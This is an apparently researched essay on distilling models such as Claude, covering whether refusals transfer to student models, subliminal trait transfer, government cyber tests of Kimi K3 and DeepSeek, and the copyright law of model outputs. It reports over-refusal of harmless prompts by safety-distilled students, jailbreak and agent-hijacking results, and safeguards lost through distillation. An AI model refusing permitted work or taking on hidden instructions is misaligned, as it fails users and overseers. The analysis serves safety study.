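Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RealSafe-R1*, used far more examples. They told R1 to refuse whenever its reasoning turned up a clear legal or ethical risk, discarded every response that was not a refusal, and trained R1's students on the remaining 15,000. The share of unsafe prompts that the 32B student fully refused in the XSTest test rose from 26.5% to 81.0%. The student also resisted jailbreaks better, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Under one kind of attack, its harm score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.73 to 0.27. Its average score on general tests barely changed.

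But the students also refused more safe requests after the training. XSTest includes 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. The share that the 32B student fully answered fell from 94.0% to 79.2%, and the 7B student's share fell from 90.0% to 9.6%. Zhang and colleagues call the increase in refusals of safe prompts slight, which poorly describes the 7B student's results. The training examples were all refusals, and the smaller students learned to refuse too broadly.

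A developer can make a student model refuse fewer harmless requests by choosing its training examples better. Wang and colleagues added as many as 915 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, with helpful answers, to the training data. The students then answered 78.1% of the borderline safe prompts instead of 68.9%, though their average safety fell from 94.0% to 90.3%. *SafeSteer* (2026) altered a teacher model until it refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, yet the students learned its safety behaviour without learning to refuse harmless requests. A rival cannot alter Claude in this way, so its best option is to select the answers it trains on.

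*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that a student model's safety varies with the reasoning model that taught it, and that a bigger or more capable teacher does not reliably produce a safer student.

Wang and colleagues also removed the written reasoning from their 1,000 examples and kept only the final answers. The 1.5B student then gave safe answers 54.1% of the time instead of 90.3%, and the 8B student 89.5% instead of 94.6%. Anthropic makes Claude's abilities harder for a rival to copy by withholding its reasoning, but this result suggests that it may also make Claude's caution harder to copy. The effect was smaller in larger students, so it may not matter much for a very large one. Ordinary chat models, which do not reason at length before they answer, did slightly better without the reasoning.

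### Students that became less safe

Most distillers want a model that can write code or answer customers, so they collect ordinary examples of that work. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) had already shown that when users adapt safety-tuned models such as Llama and GPT-3.5 Turbo to their own purposes, even common, harmless training data can weaken the models' safety, though less than harmful data does.

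*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports the same effect in distillation. Safety-tuned student models from several families learned harmless tasks from a teacher model. They became better at following instructions, but also more willing to follow harmful ones. The researchers adjusted only a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA. They expect safety to decline when a developer adjusts all the weights too, but the size of the decline could differ.

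A medical experiment produced a larger effect. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) used Meditron-7B, a medical model, as the teacher and Llama 3 8B as the student, and tested both on 50 harmful medical prompts.

| Model | Unsafe answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B before distillation | 23 |
| Meditron-7B, the teacher | 33 |
| Llama 3 8B after distillation | 43 |

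The student trained only on the teacher's answers and became less safe than the teacher. The paper concludes that copying a model's abilities does not copy its safety. That conclusion is fair given these numbers, but Meditron, the teacher, was not very safe itself and gave unsafe answers to two thirds of the prompts. Some of the increase in unsafe answers may also come from greater skill, because a model that has learned to write detailed medical answers can give a detailed harmful answer where it used to give a vague one.

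These results fit the idea that refusals carry over only if the data contain them. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) is a harder case. It describes an attempt to make student models safer by training them on responses from OpenAI's o1-mini, against which only 3.1% of jailbreaks succeeded across many languages. Every student became less safe. The jailbreak success rate against Qwen3-8B rose from 5.7% to 8.3%, and Gemma-2-2B-IT had the most serious decline in safety. Results improved in a few languages, by about five to ten prompts each.

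So a careful teacher is not enough, even when the training is meant to improve safety. o1-mini's students were fairly safe to begin with, while R1's had a lot of room to improve, but this difference does not seem to explain why o1-mini's students got worse. Wang and colleagues also trained ordinary safety-tuned models on their 1,000 examples, and those improved too. The safe-answer rate of Qwen2.5 7B, for instance, rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

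The selection of examples is a more likely explanation, though nobody has tested it across the two studies. When Wang and colleagues used 1,000 examples with middling scores instead of top scores, their 1.5B student reached 76.0% rather than 90.3%. But even the middling examples were much better than none, so quality may not account for the whole difference.

*DART* (2026) suggests another reason why caution gets lost. In its experiment, a student was trained on a teacher's reasoning about when it is right to treat demographic groups differently. The student learned the reasoning but not the restraint that kept the teacher's answers safe. The paper proposes that distillation passes on explicit knowledge better than implicit limits on behaviour. This is plausible and would explain why refusals with written reasons transferred so well in Wang's experiment, because the reasons make the limits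 explicit. *DART* then checked the student's answers and repaired the harmful ones. The final model was less toxic than the original and more accurate, at 68.8% against 39.0%.

Models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 are the best-known example of safeguards being lost. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that one such model was less safe than the safety-tuned model it started from, a more direct comparison than the one between R1's students and the ordinary versions of Qwen and Llama. But the same paper found R1 itself well behind OpenAI's o3-mini on safety, and according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), R1 had not had extensive safety training. Its students may simply have copied R1's weak safeguards, in which case the result doesn't show what would happen to a model distilled from Claude.

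"Safety" also covers several kinds of behaviour, which do not move together. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary instruction-tuned ones:

| Test | Ordinary models | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic text after harmless prompts | 17.7% | 20.3% |
| Stereotyped answers after harmless prompts | 4.9% | 10.5% |
| Leaks of private information in one kind of attack | 96.5% | 49.7% |

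The distilled models were about as toxic as the ordinary ones, twice as prone to stereotypes and much better at protecting private information. Distillation therefore appeared to preserve, damage or improve safety, depending on the measure.

### Traits hidden in unrelated text

All of this assumes that a student learns what its examples visibly show. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found an exception, which they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it write unrelated text, such as lists of numbers. A student trained on the numbers acquired the trait too. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises the finding this way: the trait passes on as long as the teacher and student share a base model, the pre-trained model each started from. If caution spread this way, a rival model could acquire some of Claude's caution by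 training only on code that Claude wrote.

A simplified version of the mathematics shows why a shared starting point helps. Suppose the student has weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher has weights $\theta_0 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the small change that gave it the trait. On any input $x$, the two models' outputs differ by about $J(x)\Delta$, where the matrix $J(x)$ gives the effect of each weight on each output. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by $\delta$:

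$$\delta = \eta\,J(x)^{\top}J(x)\,\Delta, \qquad \Delta\cdot\delta = \eta\,\lVert J(x)\Delta\rVert^{2} \ge 0$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The second expression is never negative, and it is positive when the student moves in the same general direction as the teacher did. This holds even if $x$ has nothing to do with owls. But the argument needs both models to start from $\theta_0$. In two unrelated models, the millionth weight of one has nothing to do with the millionth weight of the other, so moving the student's weights in the direction $\Delta$ would have no particular meaning.

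Only Anthropic has Claude's base model, so DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba start from different ones. The relevant evidence therefore comes from later experiments in which the student and teacher have different base models, and their results conflict.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained Qwen and OLMo models on each other's numbers and found no transfer of a preference for cats, dogs or tigers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a small effect between Qwen and Llama after training on a million number sequences. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested an ability instead of a preference. It used a teacher that was very good at counting letters and trained students on its answers to everyday instructions unrelated to counting.

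| Experiment | Teacher and student | Trait | Without the trait-bearing data | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* | Qwen to Llama | Naming the cat as its favourite | 0 of 1,000 answers | A few per cent |
| *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* | Qwen to OLMo | Naming the cat as its favourite | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* | OLMo to Qwen | Naming the cat as its favourite | 2.0% | 1.2% |
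| *Beyond Owls* | Qwen to Nemotron | Counting letters | 9.3% | 9.5% |

The effects were much larger when the models shared a base. A Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers after training on the same million sequences that barely affected Llama. In the counting experiment, a Qwen student gained 16.8 points, or 32.5 in the most favourable set-up.

The condition has exceptions. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that traits can pass between models that differ in their starting weights, training text, size and architecture. The researchers used models fresh from pre-training, not finished chatbots. There is also some evidence that traits pass between model families more easily through ordinary language than through numbers, and anyone distilling Claude collects ordinary language and code.

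Still, a rival with its own base model probably won't inherit much caution by accident. The effect is weak or absent between unrelated models, and these experiments tested favourite animals and counting, not refusals. The finding matters more to a developer that distils its own models, since the teacher and student may well share a base.

### Government tests of Kimi and DeepSeek

The models at the centre of the distillation allegations are far larger than the student models in these experiments. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, has run the main public tests of these larger models. It ran its most recent test of a Kimi model jointly with the UK's AI Security Institute.

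In July 2026, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) assessed Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the offensive work in the tests. It was less capable than the best American models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. On 41 tasks based on flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so on 20 tasks on average.

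The result shows only that K3's safeguards were inadequate for this kind of request. It does not show that K3 refuses less than Claude or GPT, because the testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability.

K3 is weak at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may be because K3 trained mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agentic tasks. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with hacking, so few such answers could have reached Moonshot. If that is right, K3 did not inherit the filters, but they still protected the public a little by limiting what it learned about hacking. K3 may also have trailed the best American models for other reasons, including less computing power and less training on security work, and nobody outside Moonshot can tell which mattered.

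CAISI's earlier tests provide less evidence about safeguards. Its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking covered only capabilities and political censorship. The model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English. It is unlikely to have learned that difference from American teacher models, so at least some of its behaviour probably comes from other data or from Moonshot's own training. CAISI also found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable than leading American ones to agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in emails, web pages or code that the model reads.

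None of these tests can show that distillation caused a weakness. Moonshot and DeepSeek chose their own base models, training data, safety tuning and filters, and any of these could explain the results. The American agencies say that DeepSeek distilled American models for both V3 and R1, yet Thoughtology found some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than V3. If the agencies are right, distillation alone cannot explain that gap, though R1's extra training in reasoning might.

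Good test results would not prove that the safeguards had passed to the rival model. The joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee published in November 2026 warns that Chinese models can behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

To isolate the effect of Claude's answers on a rival model's safety, a company would have to train two copies of the rival model, one on Claude's answers and the other on equally good answers from another source, and then give both the same safety tuning. Moonshot and DeepSeek have published no such comparison.

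### What the student's developer decides

Moonshot has published a different comparison, which shows the effect of its own choices. On October 23, 2026, it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as K3 with much more post-training. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training data and practice tasks but kept the model's general coding skills. Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

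Moonshot also trained a similar version without the cuts and gave both an in-house test of finding and exploiting software flaws. The table also includes scores for two other models, taken from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
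| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. They also moved it from above DeepSeek's open model to below it, as Moonshot said it intended. But the released model is still much better at hacking than K3 was. Moonshot greatly improved these skills within about three months, even while holding them back, so any gap left by Claude's filters did not last long.

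Removing dangerous knowledge has an advantage over teaching a model to refuse, because a skill the model never fully learned is missing from every copy. Baptista points out that once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot restrict access to the model, monitor its use or update its safeguards. DeepSeek acknowledges in its R1 paper that further training by others can weaken the protections in a public model. Someone with enough data and computing power could also teach the model the missing skill.

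Experiments show that a student model can reproduce its teacher's refusals, and even behave better than the teacher usually does, when the student's developer selects good examples. Those results come from models of up to 32 billion weights, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion. Experiments also show that a student can become less cautious when it trains on harmless tasks, and sometimes when its developer is trying to make it safer. No experiment has measured either effect in a large commercial model distilled from Claude.

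Even so, restoring refusals seems to take far less data than the distillation itself. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 examples, whereas MiniMax allegedly collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. A company that can distill a model on that scale can also restore refusals and test that the model refuses. If its model still helps with dangerous requests, the reason is probably the company's priorities more than distillation. The company also decides whether to use filters and account checks, but it can enforce them only while it runs the model on its own servers.

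## The interoperability reasoning applied to distillation

The developer of a student model decides how cautious the model will be. The teacher's developer could use copyright to influence that decision, or to stop the distillation, only if the distiller copied something that copyright protects. Sun's engineers wrote the declarations that Google copied, and the Supreme Court assumed that copyright covered them. Nobody writes Claude's answers in the way those engineers wrote the declarations, so a distillation lawsuit may end before a court reaches fair use.

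### Whether a model's answers have an author

In 2019 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register the copyright in a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". He listed the Creativity Machine, a system he had built, as the only author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused because no human had created the picture. A unanimous panel of the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), in an opinion by Judge Patricia Millett.

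The Copyright Act does not define "author", so Millett looked at how Congress used the word. A copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, certain rights pass to the author's widow, widower or children, and transferring a copyright requires a signature. She reasoned that these rules make sense only if authors are people, and that Congress treated machines as tools that authors use. A company can own what its employees write because the Act allows it to be "considered the author", but a human still has to create the work.

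On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). That refusal sets no precedent, but the Seventh Circuit had already held that authors must be human.

Millett left open whether an AI's developer can be the author of its output. She said that people can own works they make with AI, and that the author may be "the person who created, operated, or used" it. Thaler argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but he raised the point too late for the court to decide it. Anthropic could make a similar argument about Claude's output, since its staff chose the training material and shaped how the model answers.

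That argument would probably fail under the standard in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), a study of whether AI outputs qualify for copyright. The Office concluded that copyright does not cover purely AI-generated material, or material where a human had too little control over the expression. Anthropic's staff do not know what a customer will ask or which words Claude will use in reply.

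The person who typed the question has a somewhat better claim, although the Office thinks that prompts alone do not give the user enough control with current technology. Universal Music Group told the Office that such a user is like someone who asks a musician friend for "a pretty love song in a major key" and then claims to have co-written it. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag would instead treat a user as the author if the instructions were detailed enough for the output to reflect the user's own conception.

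Even if the three professors are right, their view does not help the developer of the teacher model. The distiller writes the prompts in a distillation campaign, so if detailed prompts make someone an author, they make the distiller the author.

The developer may also have given away whatever rights it had, as OpenAI does when it assigns ChatGPT's outputs to users. If a developer made the assignment conditional on obeying its terms of use, a distiller who broke them would receive no rights, but the developer would keep only the rights it started with, which are probably none. Karim concludes that training on outputs that copyright doesn't protect does not infringe, "at least under traditional doctrine".

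An American owner also normally has to apply to register a work before suing over it, and registration gave SAS Institute a presumption that its copyright was valid. The Copyright Office requires applicants to disclose any significant AI-generated material, and it would almost certainly refuse to register a million answers generated by Claude. Anthropic could sue after a refusal, but it would not have that presumption.

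A developer might object that denying copyright to a model's answers defeats the purpose of copyright. Breyer wrote in *Google v. Oracle* that copyright exists to encourage works "that others might reproduce more cheaply", and a model's answers fit that description well. Millett quoted the same passage. She answered Thaler's version of the objection by saying that machines do not respond to economic incentives, that people can still own what they make with a machine's help, and that any change is up to Congress. The Copyright Office considered a new kind of right for AI-generated content and found no case for one.

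### Human writing inside a model's answers

Some of the text a distiller collects may still have a human author. The Copyright Office says people keep the rights to their own work where it remains perceptible in an AI output, and can also hold rights in their creative selection or arrangement of outputs. For example, it registered the text and layout of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* but not the individual images, which the image generator Midjourney produced.

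| Text in the distiller's data | Likely owner | Could the teacher's developer sue over it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions that the chatbot repeats | The company that wrote them | Yes, if it wrote them and they are original enough |
| Replies that the developer's staff wrote for safety tuning and the model repeats | The developer | Yes, with the same condition |
| Passages from a book or program that the model memorised | The author or publisher | No |
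| Creative wording from a prompt that reappears in the answer | Whoever wrote the prompt, usually the distiller | No |
| A collection of answers that someone chose and arranged | The person who chose them, or that person's employer | Only if its own staff did this |
| Everything else the model composed | Nobody | No |

A distiller whose data falls entirely in the last row has copied nothing that anyone owns, so it would not need a fair use defense.

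### Matching the parts of Java to the parts of a model service

The comparison with *Google v. Oracle* looks natural because both disputes involve an API. A program that wants an answer from a model sends a request in a fixed format. This invented example is typical:

```json
{
  "model": "teacher-1",
  "max_tokens": 300,
  "input": "Write a function that returns the larger of two numbers."
}
```

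The names on the left work much like the declaration of `max` in Java. If a rival's service recognises the same names, a customer can switch to it by changing the address its program sends requests to and the model name. If the rival calls the second field `length_limit` instead, the customer has to edit every program that uses that field.

| In Java | In a model service | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
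| Declaring code, such as the name `max` and its two inputs | The request format, such as `max_tokens` and `input` | Well: people wrote both, and customers' programs depend on both |
| Implementing code, which compares the two numbers | The weights and the software that runs them | Partly: both do the work behind the interface, but programmers write code, whereas weights come from training |
| The result, such as 6 | The model's answer | Badly: the number 6 has no wording to copy, and Google did not need Java's results to build Android |

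Google could copy Java's declarations without copying the implementing code because the two are separate. A distiller takes only the teacher model's outputs, but those outputs help set the student model's weights, which are the counterpart of implementing code.

If Google had run Java's `max` a million times, saved the results and trained a program on them until it reliably returned the larger number, it would have copied neither Java's declaring code nor its implementing code. The saved numbers would be unprotected facts. World Programming used the same method, except that it relied on programmers instead of training. *Google v. Oracle* has little bearing on this method because the case concerned copied code.

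The Court's reason for excusing Google also applies poorly to distillation. Java programmers had learned thousands of names that worked only on platforms that declared them. But people who use Claude mostly write ordinary language, which every competing model accepts.

A distiller could answer that businesses spend months adjusting their prompts to one model's behavior, such as how it lays out a table or when it asks for more information. A student model that behaved the same way would save them from redoing that work. The point is reasonable, and SAS customers with years of old programs were in a similar position. But this argument would make everything the model does part of the interface. Google copied the names of commands and wrote its own code to carry them out, whereas the distiller would also be claiming a right to the work behind the interface.

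### A rival that copies the request format

Suppose a company trains a model without using any of Claude's answers, then copies all 60 field names from the format programs use to send requests to Claude. A bank with 200 programs written for Claude can now try the new model without rewriting them. Copying request formats is already common. DeepSeek's service, for example, accepts requests in OpenAI's format.

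The company may not need fair use to copy the API format. A name like `max_tokens` is too short for copyright, and the format as a whole looks like a method of operation, which section 102(b) excludes from copyright. In *Lotus v. Borland* (1995), which Karim cites, the First Circuit let a competitor copy a spreadsheet program's menu commands because they were a method of operation. The Supreme Court divided evenly over the case in 1996, which left the ruling in place but set no national precedent. A cautious judge could still assume that copyright covers the format, as Breyer did for the interface in *Google v. Oracle*, and decide the case on fair use.

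The fair use factors would then favour the company:

- **Purpose:** It wants customers to keep using programs and skills they already have, with a new model behind them. That is the kind of justification *Warhol* asks for.
- **Nature of the work:** The format is at least as functional as Java's declarations.
- **Amount:** It took only the names that existing programs use. If it had also copied the explanations in Anthropic's manual, it would have repeated World Programming's mistake with the SAS manuals.
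- **Market:** Anthropic would lose customers to a direct competitor, which makes this factor less favourable than it was for Google. But those customers would be choosing a better or cheaper model. The format had only made it expensive for them to leave, and Breyer did not think copyright should reward an owner for that.

The company would probably win on the ground of compatibility, an issue the Supreme Court did not have to decide in Google's case. But it has not distilled anything. The format is all it needs to work with software written for Claude, so it could not use that kind of interoperability to justify also collecting Claude's answers.

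### A rival trained on a million coding answers

Suppose a company writes a million programming questions, sends them to Claude, and trains a coding model on the replies. It then sells the model to the same programmers who use Claude.

If Claude composed every answer, nobody owns a copyright in them, and Anthropic cannot prove the valid copyright that *Feist* requires for an infringement claim. The company that trained on the answers then wins without having to show fair use, as World Programming did in Texas. Whether it needed a million answers, and why it wanted them, does not affect the copyright claim.

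The fair use factors would matter only if Congress or a court gave Anthropic a copyright in the answers. The parties would then disagree most about purpose. On September 1, 2026, the US Justice Department told the New York judge hearing the combined lawsuits against OpenAI that training language models on copyrighted works is highly transformative. It wanted the judge to consider training separately from any infringing text a model later produces. In *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, Sag (2026) writes that the department "mostly gets it right".

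Anthropic would rely on the *Ross* appeal, in which the panel judged the use by the finished product, not the training, and found that the product served the same purpose as Westlaw. Judge Montgomery-Reeves also noted that Thomson Reuters had used the headnotes to train its own AI search product. AI developers likewise train small models on the answers of their large ones, so a company that trained a rival model on Claude's answers would be using them much as their owner does.

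The nature of the work would help the company, because computer code is functional. The amount copied and the effect on the market would not, because the company saved whole answers when it could have hired programmers to write examples, and its model takes customers from Claude. A court that followed *Ross* would probably reject its fair use defense. The company is safe from a copyright claim because the answers have no human author, and *Google v. Oracle* has very little to do with it.

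### A rival whose training data repeats human-written text

Some of Claude's answers will repeat what a person wrote. If one answer in a thousand contains a long passage from a programming manual or somebody's code that Claude memorised during pre-training, a distiller who collects a million answers will have copies of 1,000 protected passages. Those passages belong to publishers and programmers, and Anthropic's terms cannot give the distiller rights that Anthropic never had.

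The distiller infringes even if it does not know the passages are there, unless fair use excuses the copying. Sag notes in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* that Bibas rejected Ross's defence of innocent infringement. The Copyright Act sets damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work that its owner registered in time, and more if the infringement was wilful. If the passages came from 1,000 such works, the ordinary range would be $750,000 to $30 million.

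Fair use would decide this case, and the result depends mostly on what the distiller sells:

| Factor | A general coding model that never repeats the passages | A programming tutor that recites the manual |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Probably transformative, as two San Francisco judges found of training on books | The same as the manual's |
| Nature of the work | Manuals and code are more factual or functional than novels | The same |
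| Amount | Whole passages, though the distiller did not seek them out | Whole passages, which also reach the public |
| Market | Little direct harm, though the student may help flood the market for manuals | Students may stop buying the manual |
| Likely result | Fair use | Infringement |

A distiller can lower the risk by searching its data for long matches with published text and deleting them. If it doesn't, the text's owners can argue that it kept passages it didn't need.

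Anthropic would have a claim of its own only if its staff wrote the passages. Suppose its employees wrote 2,000 sample replies to dangerous requests for safety tuning, and Claude repeats some of them almost word for word. A judge could compare the distiller's data with the originals, as Bibas compared Ross's questions with the headnotes, and Anthropic could point to customers it had lost. Copyright might protect a page of careful advice to someone in distress, but a one-line refusal is too short.

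Enforcing that copyright could make student models less safe. A distiller worried about a lawsuit would delete the answers most likely to contain staff writing. Many of those answers would be refusals and warnings, and training on them can make a student more cautious.

### Was the copying necessary?

The distiller's argument that copying is necessary starts from *Sega*. The teacher model's weights are kept on a private server, so a distiller can learn how the model behaves only from its answers. If statistical relationships in text count as functional elements, as Hwang argued in support of Ross, a distiller needs to copy those answers as much as Accolade needed to copy Sega's code.

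By contrast, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues in a brief against OpenAI that *Google v. Oracle* and the reverse-engineering cases are distinguishable from AI training. The developer of a teacher model could add that Reinhardt expected no need for disassembly where users can see how a program works, and that every customer can see a chatbot's behaviour, so a distiller can study its answers without training on them.

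As in *Connectix*, the result depends on how one describes the aim. Sag points out that other smartphones worked without making development easy for Java programmers, so Google needed the declarations only for the aim the Court accepted.

A distiller could say it aims to build a model that responds to existing prompts as Claude does, and that claim could be tested with evidence. Suppose a bank has adjusted 1,000 prompts for Claude. An independently trained model handles 900 of them correctly, while a student model trained on Claude's answers handles 980. The distiller could say that it needed Claude's answers to handle the additional 80.

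But the student may handle those 80 because it learned from Claude's answers to solve harder problems, not because the prompts depend on Claude's habits. Even if the prompts do depend on those habits, the distiller has justified copying only the answers that would teach them. Teaching them might take a few thousand examples of layout and tone. It would not require the 13 million exchanges about coding and tool use that Anthropic attributes to MiniMax. Necessity is therefore a plausible argument for copying a small, narrowly chosen set of answers, but a weak one for copying a model's abilities in general.

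### Replacing the teacher

Sag thinks Bibas confused the purpose of Ross's copying with its effect on the market. To Sag, the only thing that might set Ross's engine apart from a plagiarism detector is that Ross used Westlaw's material to compete directly with Westlaw. He suggested that the 2025 ruling might even help OpenAI against *The New York Times*, since a chatbot and a newspaper do not compete in the same way. The same reasoning hurts a distiller's case, because a chatbot trained on ChatGPT's answers competes with ChatGPT.

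The distiller responds that copyright does not protect an owner from every lost sale, as Judge Canby held in *Connectix*, and that a student model generates its own answers. Karim compares distillation to a student attending a professor's lectures, taking careful notes and later building a shorter course from them. If the new course uses the professor's ideas in different words, the professor has lost business to a course that is not a copy.

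The comparison leaves out the copying of the answers, which resembles recording the lectures word for word. Courts also may not treat the different wording as decisive. Sterne Kessler took the Third Circuit's questions at the *Ross* hearing as a sign that the judges doubted a system with the same end function as the original could be fair use, and the ruling confirmed this.

Canby's approach seems better for a student model whose answers don't resemble the teacher's, because it keeps copyright from protecting the teacher's function. But after *Ross*, a distiller whose case reached the question of fair use could not count on that approach, at least in the Third Circuit.

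The developer might also claim the licence fees it could have charged for training on its outputs. The Copyright Alliance says that robust licensing markets for AI training exist. Publishers can point to actual deals, but a developer whose terms forbid using its outputs to train any competing model offers competitors no such licence. Its claim would come close to the circular argument that Breyer warned about.

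### Access by false accounts

Legal Layer argues that the legality of distillation depends mainly on how the distiller got the outputs. In copyright law, the argument for counting the use of false accounts against a fair use defence comes from *Atari*. Atari lost that defence for copying Nintendo's source code because it had obtained the code through a false statement to the Copyright Office. A company that hides its identity to reach Claude also uses deception to get text it would not otherwise receive. The *Ross* panel was ready to count similar conduct against Ross, though Breyer had doubted in *Google* that bad faith matters.

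The distiller can point out that Nintendo kept its source code secret, whereas Anthropic sells Claude's answers to millions of people. The distiller uses deception to get an account, but then receives the same answers as honest customers.

In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup treated access and training as separate questions, according to Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025). A judge could do the same for distillation, leaving the false accounts to contract or computer access law and judging the training on the four fair use factors. That seems right for ordinary answers, since lying to open the accounts did not change what the distiller copied. A court would have a stronger reason to count the lie against fair use if the distiller used it to extract hidden instructions or reasoning that the developer had restricted, as Atari did with the source code. If nobody owns the answers, the false accounts cannot create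 a copyright claim.

According to Legal Layer, Article 4 of the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive allows anyone to analyse works by computer, including to train commercial models, unless the owner has reserved its rights. But the article covers only works the copier has lawful access to, so a distiller who used fraudulent credentials could not rely on it.

### Could a court count safeguards as a public benefit?

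In *Google v. Oracle*, the Court weighed the public benefits of the copying against the copyright owner's likely losses. In a distillation case, if the distilled model helps people attack computer networks, the developer's opponents will want the judge to count that harm. The developer will want credit for making a safe model widely available if the model is cheap and still refuses the requests its teacher model refuses.

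The law leaves some room for this. Congress wrote that the factors "shall include" the four in section 107, so a judge may consider others. Breyer asked whether the benefits were related to the creation of new expression, but he gave that question as an example. Reinhardt and Canby both considered what the public would gain from the copier's product.

The argument against counting safeguards is that they have nothing to do with the reasons for copyright. Breyer was interested in new programs, and the benefit in *Sega* was more games. The fourth factor concerns the market for the copyrighted work, which a student model does not harm merely by being dangerous. A court would not usually excuse someone for pirating a chemistry textbook because the pirated edition left out the section on explosives. It would be equally odd to rule against an otherwise fair use because the new product lacks a safety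 feature that the original had.

The evidence would also be hard to weigh, because the judge would have to separate the effect of the teacher model's answers on the student model's safety from the effects of everything else the student's developer did.

The arguments against considering safety are more persuasive when a court is deciding whether copying is fair. Safety fits better into the choice of remedy after a court finds infringement. A judge considering an injunction must ask whether it would serve the public interest, and the answer can depend on what the product does. A court could let a distiller keep selling its model on condition that it restores the refusals. But the developer must first win its copyright claim, and it probably can't if its model composed all the answers.

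### The court cases compared

World Programming's method most resembles distillation, while Ross has the most similar facts because it used a competitor's text for training. No defendant in these cases copied sentences that a machine had composed.

| Case | What the defendant copied | How it got the material | Purpose | Rivalry | Result | Closeness to distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sega v. Accolade* (1992) | Whole game programs, during development | Bought cartridges | Make games that ran on Sega's console | Competing games | Probably fair use; injunction lifted | Low to medium: copied to learn how a system worked, then wrote its own code |
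| *Atari v. Nintendo* (1992) | The lock program's source code | A false statement to the Copyright Office | Unlock Nintendo's console | Competing games | Injunction against Atari upheld | Low in method; relevant to false accounts |
| *Sony v. Connectix* (2000) | The console's built-in software, during development | Bought a console | Run PlayStation games on a computer | Replaced the console | Fair use | Medium: built a substitute that behaved like the original |
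| *Google v. Oracle* (2021) | 11,500 lines of declaring code | Took them from Java without a licence | Let programmers use familiar commands on phones | Partial and disputed | Fair use | Low: copied an interface and used none of Java's outputs |
| *SAS v. World Programming* (2010–2023) | The program's functions and formats, and some wording from its manuals | Bought copies, then broke the licence | Run customers' existing programs | Direct | Copyright claims over the program failed; about $79 million for breach of licence and unfair trade practices | High in method: matched a rival's outputs, but programmers wrote the code |
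| *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) | Books | Bought some and pirated others | Train a general language model | The authors sold books, not chatbots | Training was fair use; the pirated library was not | Medium: trained a model that writes, but not on a rival model's outputs |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2026) | 2,243 headnotes | Used a contractor after Thomson Reuters refused a licence | Train a legal search engine | Direct | Not fair use | High in purpose: trained a substitute on a rival's text, but people wrote the text |
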